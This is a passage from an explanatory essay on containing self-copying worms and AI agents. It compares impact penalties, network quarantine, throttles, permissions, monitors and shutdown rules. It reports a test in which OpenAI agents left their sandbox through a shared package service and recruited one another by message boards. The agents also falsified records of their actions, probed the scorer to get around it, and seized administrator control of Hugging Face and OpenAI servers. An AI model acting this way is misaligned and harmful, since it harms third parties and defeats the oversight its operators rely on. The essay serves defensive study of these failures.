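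A penalty can still work against an agent with harmful instructions if someone else controls the penalty. In Overman and Bayati's coding test, the agent had secret orders to plant security flaws, but a method outside the agent chose between patches. With WannaCry and NotPetya, nobody who could have imposed a penalty wanted to prevent the harm.

### Scoring the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack anyone, so it would have had reason to set a penalty. Attainable utility preservation seems to fit best because it counts gains in ability. An agent that takes administrator-level control of another company's servers can do far more than before, so its impact score should rise sharply. Relative reachability would probably have missed most of the attack, since copying private data doesn't make any state harder to reach and the agents destroyed little.

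Even the better measure would have handled recruitment poorly. An agent that posts a useful message gains little control itself, and the agent that acts on the message is penalized for only part of the result.

All these formulas assume that an agent cares about its own reward, and the agents' behavior also weakens that assumption. Many agents had seen the correct flag for their task and believed this disqualified them. Recruiters used this belief to persuade them. One told an agent that it had no score left to lose and that an experiment could save hundreds of others. According to Wijk and colleagues, a number of agents crashed or ended their own runs in such experiments. A penalty on its own score might not deter an agent that has already accepted failure for the sake of the group.

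The agents had expected something like a penalty, because they thought the scorer would reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. This expectation led them to study the scorer instead of stopping, and that led them to Hugging Face. They might have treated an impact penalty calculated by the same scorer as another obstacle to get around. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, mostly small trials. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own graders and monitors use. If the agents could alter those logs, a penalty calculated from them would be unreliable.

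A penalty during training might have done more than one during the test. The post with the altered timestamp was one example of training rewarding an agent for going out of bounds. In another that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but got hold of the original, submitted an exact copy and earned a reward. If such rewards encouraged the habit, a penalty might have discouraged it, provided that the impact measure detected the intrusion and the penalty was weighted heavily enough to exceed the reward. This is the most hopeful case for impact measures, but it is untested.

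### A price and a prohibition

In the law of war, Article 51 bans an attack if nobody can limit its effects as required, however valuable the target. An impact measure only subtracts a penalty for the effects from the agent's reward, so a large enough task reward will outweigh it. If a designer doubles the task reward and leaves the penalty's weight unchanged, the agent will accept twice as much impact.

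The proportionality rule is more like an impact measure, but lawyers apply it only to attacks that the ban doesn't already prohibit. Using an impact measure on its own amounts to applying the proportionality rule without first checking the ban.

The contrast between a penalty and a constraint is less sharp in mathematics than in law. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty with exactly the right weight gives an agent the same best behaviour as a fixed cap on impact. However, the designer has to find that weight, and the cap applies only to the impact that the formula measures. If the estimate leaves out half the network, the cap does too. A low estimate from a program doesn't settle the legal question of whether anyone can limit the effects.

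Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty because a flat ban would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, but they accept that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid. Uninvited copying onto strangers' computers seems closer to that case than to the omelette, because hardly any legitimate task requires it. For worms, at least, the law's ban looks better suited to the danger than a penalty.

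### When the harm is rare and very large

Self-copying programs tend to produce uneven outcomes. Many copies may die out after a few infections, while one that gets past that stage can reach most of the world's vulnerable machines. Suppose that a release infects 10 machines in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and a million in the remaining case, for an average of about 110. An agent that weighs average impact against reward would treat this release like one certain to infect 110 machines, and could go ahead with it for a moderately valuable task.

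Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein propose, doesn't help. If a worldwide outbreak has a one in 10,000 chance of happening with the AI on and no chance with it off, it adds only 0.0001 to the measured difference. It would add the same amount whether it closed one hospital or every hospital.

Overman and Bayati's guarantee has a similar weakness, because no single loss can count for more than 1. A target of 5 per cent permits 500 full violations in 10,000 actions, and a worldwide outbreak would count as only one. Overman and Bayati recommend combining their method with monitoring individual actions for extreme risks.

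These formulas all assume that somebody knows the probability. The history of worms doesn't provide it, because programs that failed early left few traces. An author who guesses one in a million when the true figure is one in a hundred will get a reassuring score from any of the formulas.

### What researchers have tested

None of the published experiments on these measures tested self-copying or the spread of instructions among many agents. SafeLife comes closest, because a disturbance can travel across its grid, but nothing in it makes working copies of the agent. In Overman and Bayati's tests with language models, several models scored the actions, but only one agent carried them out. Armstrong's robots appear only in worked examples.

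The confidence ratings in the table are judgements about how directly each verdict follows from a known property of the measures.

| Case | Property that matters | Likely verdict (inferred) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | The penalty depends on predicted spread | Little help, because the author's forecast was badly wrong | High |
| Welchia | Many measures count welcome changes as impact | A penalty for patching, which the reward for each machine might outweigh | Medium |
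| Stuxnet | The weight must leave room for the intended damage | Destruction allowed, and spread to bystanders barely penalised | Medium |
| WannaCry | Whoever releases the program sets the weight | No restraint | High |
| NotPetya | Whoever releases the program sets the weight | No restraint in Ukraine, and probably none abroad | Fairly high |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Some measures penalise gains in ability, but none divides a shared effect | Some restraint on agents that seized control of servers, and little on most recruits | Low |

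## Limits placed around an agent: isolation, rate limits, monitoring and shutdown

Blocking an agent's connections or shutting it down works whatever the agent's goals are, whereas an impact measure influences only an agent designed to act on its score. Connection blocks and shutdowns could therefore, in principle, have restrained Code Red, NotPetya and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Network researchers had worked out how effective such limits need to be about two decades before they were needed for AI agents.

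### Quarantining a worm

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore and colleagues asked how fast and how widespread a defence would have to be to contain a worm like Code Red. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. They counted the worm as contained if it infected no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines within 24 hours, and required this in 95 per cent of runs to allow for bad luck early in an outbreak.

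They compared two defences. A *blacklist* holds the addresses of infected machines, and every other machine ignores traffic from them. A *content filter* recognises the worm's traffic and drops it wherever it comes from. If every machine on the internet took part, the blacklist worked as long as it listed each machine within 20 minutes of infection. The filter worked as long as it started within the first two hours of the outbreak.

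The reproduction number explains the 20 minutes. At ten attempts a second, an infected machine takes about that long, on average, to hit one of 360,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses. A blacklist that acts sooner cuts off each infected machine before it has infected an average of one other, so the outbreak dies out. The filter, once it starts, cuts the reproduction number to zero for every copy at once. It can start later because one infection grows to only about 400 in two hours on average, or about 0.1% of the vulnerable machines.

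Faster worms leave much less time to react. At 100 attempts a second, keeping infections to 10 per cent required reacting within 3 minutes with the blacklist or 18 minutes with the filter. At 1,000 attempts a second, the limit for the filter fell to about two minutes. Machines infected by Slammer made about 4,000 attempts a second.

Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part in filtering, using a map of the internet from the day of the Code Red outbreak and a two-hour reaction time. With filters around the customers of three quarters of all networks, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the largest internet providers did better, because other networks' traffic passes through those providers. The top ten providers covered nearly 90 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines, and filters at the top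 40 kept infections below 5 per cent.

Even filtering by the top 100 providers couldn't contain a worm that made 100 attempts a second. The providers blocked 99.7 per cent of paths, but the worm still infected at least 18 per cent of the vulnerable machines, however quickly the filter reacted. A filter doesn't clean an infected machine, so the machine keeps trying. Without filtering, it would contact about 680 vulnerable machines in a day. If 0.3 per cent of those contacts get through, it still infects two machines, and the outbreak grows. The true share that got through was probably larger, since coverage was only 98.9 per cent when the researchers counted paths between machines instead of between networks.

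### Slowing connections to new machines

A machine can also limit what it sends out. An ordinary computer mostly reconnects to the same few machines, while a fast worm contacts as many new ones as it can. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) therefore proposed a rate limit on connections to new machines only.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working rate limit on a computer's outgoing connections. The computer connects freely to the five machines it contacted most recently. Connections to any others wait in a queue, which releases one a second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections. A legitimate program that exceeds the limit is usually delayed only briefly.

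In tests, the throttle stopped a real worm called Nimda in a quarter of a second, after one connection, and Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before any. Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on a network of 16 machines:

| Machines with a throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 infected in just over 20 minutes | Full |
| 25% | All 16, slightly faster | Down about a quarter |
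| 50% | All 16, slightly faster | Down by more than half |
| 75% | About half infected in the same time; not all after 70 minutes | Down about 90% |
| 100% | No spread | None |

A throttle stops the machine that runs it from infecting others but doesn't protect that machine from infection. If three quarters of machines pass nothing on, the reproduction number falls by three quarters, so a worm that would otherwise infect more than four machines from each one it takes over can still spread. The traffic fell much more steadily than the number of infections. With a worm like Slammer, whose damage came from congestion, throttles on half the machines would probably have spared bystanders a lot of trouble while hardly reducing the number of infected machines.

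Moore and colleagues were less impressed by Williamson's original idea. They thought a throttle on every machine could make a worm spread up to ten times more slowly, but that growth would still be exponential. A tenfold delay is still useful, because it would have given owners over three hours to clean each machine infected by Code Red instead of 20 minutes. The 2003 version partly addresses the objection, since its cut-off stops a fast worm instead of slowing it. The harder problem is that each owner has to install something that mainly protects other people.

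### Permissions and separate networks for AI agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive. Roads also have traffic lights and speed cameras, which help even when the teaching has failed. The equivalents for AI agents are mostly proposals, and few have undergone tests comparable to those researchers ran on worm defences.

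Permissions determine what an agent can read, change or run. Narrow permissions reduce the number of systems it can affect and can also keep it from reaching other agents. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents set up their first message board by leaving notes on the package service. They didn't need to break in, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the service. If each run had used separate storage, other agents couldn't have read the notes.

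Network separation restricts where an agent can send data. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, says the environment wasn't truly sealed because it had access to a package service. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often have no physical connection to the internet. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had left sandboxes before and that the company couldn't patch everything a creative AI might do.

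OpenAI now bars its high-risk tests from reaching the internet, whether directly or through another service. Tests that need web material can use only a controlled service that stores copies of it. Two sets of network controls operate independently, one at the sandbox and one around the wider group of computers. Independence matters because two layers that can be bypassed by the same route give little more protection than one, and the shared package service was such a route.

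In a hacking test run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took sustained action against real people, which was no part of their task. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has, but the access that makes a test realistic also lets an agent hurt someone. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added monitoring during each run. By 1 October it could resume most testing.

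Chan and colleagues also propose *agent channels*, separate entrances through which agents would use an online service. If harmful instructions started spreading from agent to agent, the service could close that entrance without affecting people's access. For agents that use the channel, this would cut the reproduction number, as the content filter did for worms. Coverage is again the weak point, since closing a channel that few agents use can't stop much of the spread.

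### Caps and reversible actions

Like a fast blacklist, a time limit shortens the period in which one agent can affect others. In the replication tests by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so a 20-minute limit would usually have ended the run before the copy was finished. It would also end a lot of useful work. The Hugging Face attack gives some support for time limits, since it faded after the coordinators' runs stopped. But the agents had also handed unfinished work to new agents with their own budgets, so a cap would have to cover all the runs together.

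A spending cap works similarly when an agent can rent computers or pay for access to a model. An AI agent needs far more computing power than a worm, so each copy should add to the bill. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well spending caps contain an agent.

Making an agent's actions reversible limits their effects rather than their spread. Chan and colleagues call tools that do this *rollbacks*, and their examples include undoing a mistaken change to a company's pay or internal data. Rollbacks are useful even if no other company adopts them, but they depend on somebody finding everything the agent did. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The staff then had to rebuild the whole research cluster.

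Some effects can't be undone. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but it couldn't reverse the exposure of its private code. Patients still miss their appointments even if a hospital's computers work again the next morning. It makes sense to let an untested agent make changes freely only where they can be rolled back, and to require a person's approval for the rest.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

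OpenAI did not learn that the intruders were its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had locked out the last of them. It learned this by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, whose investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service.

Chan and colleagues suggest giving each running agent an identifier, much as cars have number plates. The identifier could link helper agents to the agent that created them, and connect incidents at several companies. A separate step, *identity binding*, would tie the agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. A trusted intermediary could keep that name private and release it for a legal claim. Even so, such records could expose whistleblowers or help criminals choose whom to attack.

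An identifier shortens the time before a complaint reaches someone who can stop the agent, but it doesn't lower the reproduction number by itself. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the intruders on 13 July, OpenAI would presumably have halted its tests before 19 July, when agents took over its research cluster.

Identifiers help only if the services that agents visit recognise them, which requires wide adoption. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need every agent to be registered. An investigator puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the company that provides the agent searches its records for that text. Detection was nearly perfect in tests where nobody was trying to avoid it, but the method still needs a company with records to search. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates the infrastructure for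 detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

### What OpenAI's safeguards might have prevented

After the intrusion, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards in its commercial products, which it had left out of the July tests, would have made a difference.

In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. As a crude estimate, a 100-fold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds. But recruitment would also have slowed, so the attack might not have happened at all. Part of this safeguard isn't really an outside limit, though, because the standing instructions to stay within bounds work only if the model follows them. The July agents also had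 instructions that ruled out what they did.

OpenAI's "auto-review" is closer to an outside limit. A second model checks actions that need special permission, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI tested it on runs from the intrusion and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in those runs.

The company also found that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That would have given them ample time to stop the tests if they had acted, but they did not act after the alert of 27 June.

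A new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the better monitor. After a severe alert, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued unless somebody had a good enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the alert.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it had learned what the attack looked like and revised its monitoring. A fairer trial would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen. It would also count false alarms, because people who have to halt their colleagues' work for nothing several times a week will be tempted to dismiss the next alert. Any such monitor may also become less useful over time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by AISI, found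 that many of the properties that make AI models possible to monitor are weakening.

### How much time people have

| Case | Early pace | Time available | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Infections doubled every 37 minutes | About 20 minutes to isolate each machine | 16 days before most owners had fixed the weakness |
| Slammer | Infections doubled every 8.5 seconds | Roughly 9 to 12 seconds to isolate each machine | Many sites blocked its traffic within the hour |
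| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents on the message board doubled about every half hour | Three days from internet access to the first confidential data | OpenAI recognised its own agents after 12 days |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule would have been useless against Slammer, which infected most of its victims within ten minutes. The number of agents on the message board could double only about once in half an hour. People had time to stop the intrusion, but they could not see clearly what was happening and had no rule requiring them to act.

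The events of 19 July give a rough test of that rule. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12.03 p.m. UTC. At 2.43 p.m. agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, and just before 4 p.m. they gained full control of one of the underlying machines. Staff began stopping the tests at 5.37 p.m. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the passwords and keys. However, OpenAI might not have classed this alert as severe, because it concerned unusual account activity whose cause nobody yet knew.

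Shutting everything down took longer still. By 20 July OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test, and by 23 July it thought it had shut down everything that used the research model's family. On 29 July it found and stopped one more version. The company had full authority over the computers involved and good reason to hurry, but it needed more than a week to find everything that was running.

### Copies that nobody supervises

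Each of these limits needs someone who can apply it. An administrator sets permissions, a customer sets a budget, and a company reads its models' reasoning and responds to alerts. A copy of an agent running on a stranger's server or an old TV box has no such supervisor. Nobody reads its reasoning, and a stop order from its original operator may never reach it.

The remaining ways to stop a self-copying agent are to filter its traffic or clean the infected machines one by one. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested on 33 machines doubled about every day and a half, so each copy produced another roughly every two days. To bring the reproduction number (the average number of new copies each copy makes) below one, owners would have to find and clean each machine within about two days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, by which time each copy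 would have made four or five more at the same pace. That estimate is probably too high for most company networks, which have fewer weaknesses than the researchers put in the test network, but it may be too low for household devices, which hardly anyone checks.

The provider of a hosted model can still cut off copies of an agent that depend on that model, but once copies that carry their own weights have left the network where they started, no single organisation can stop them all.
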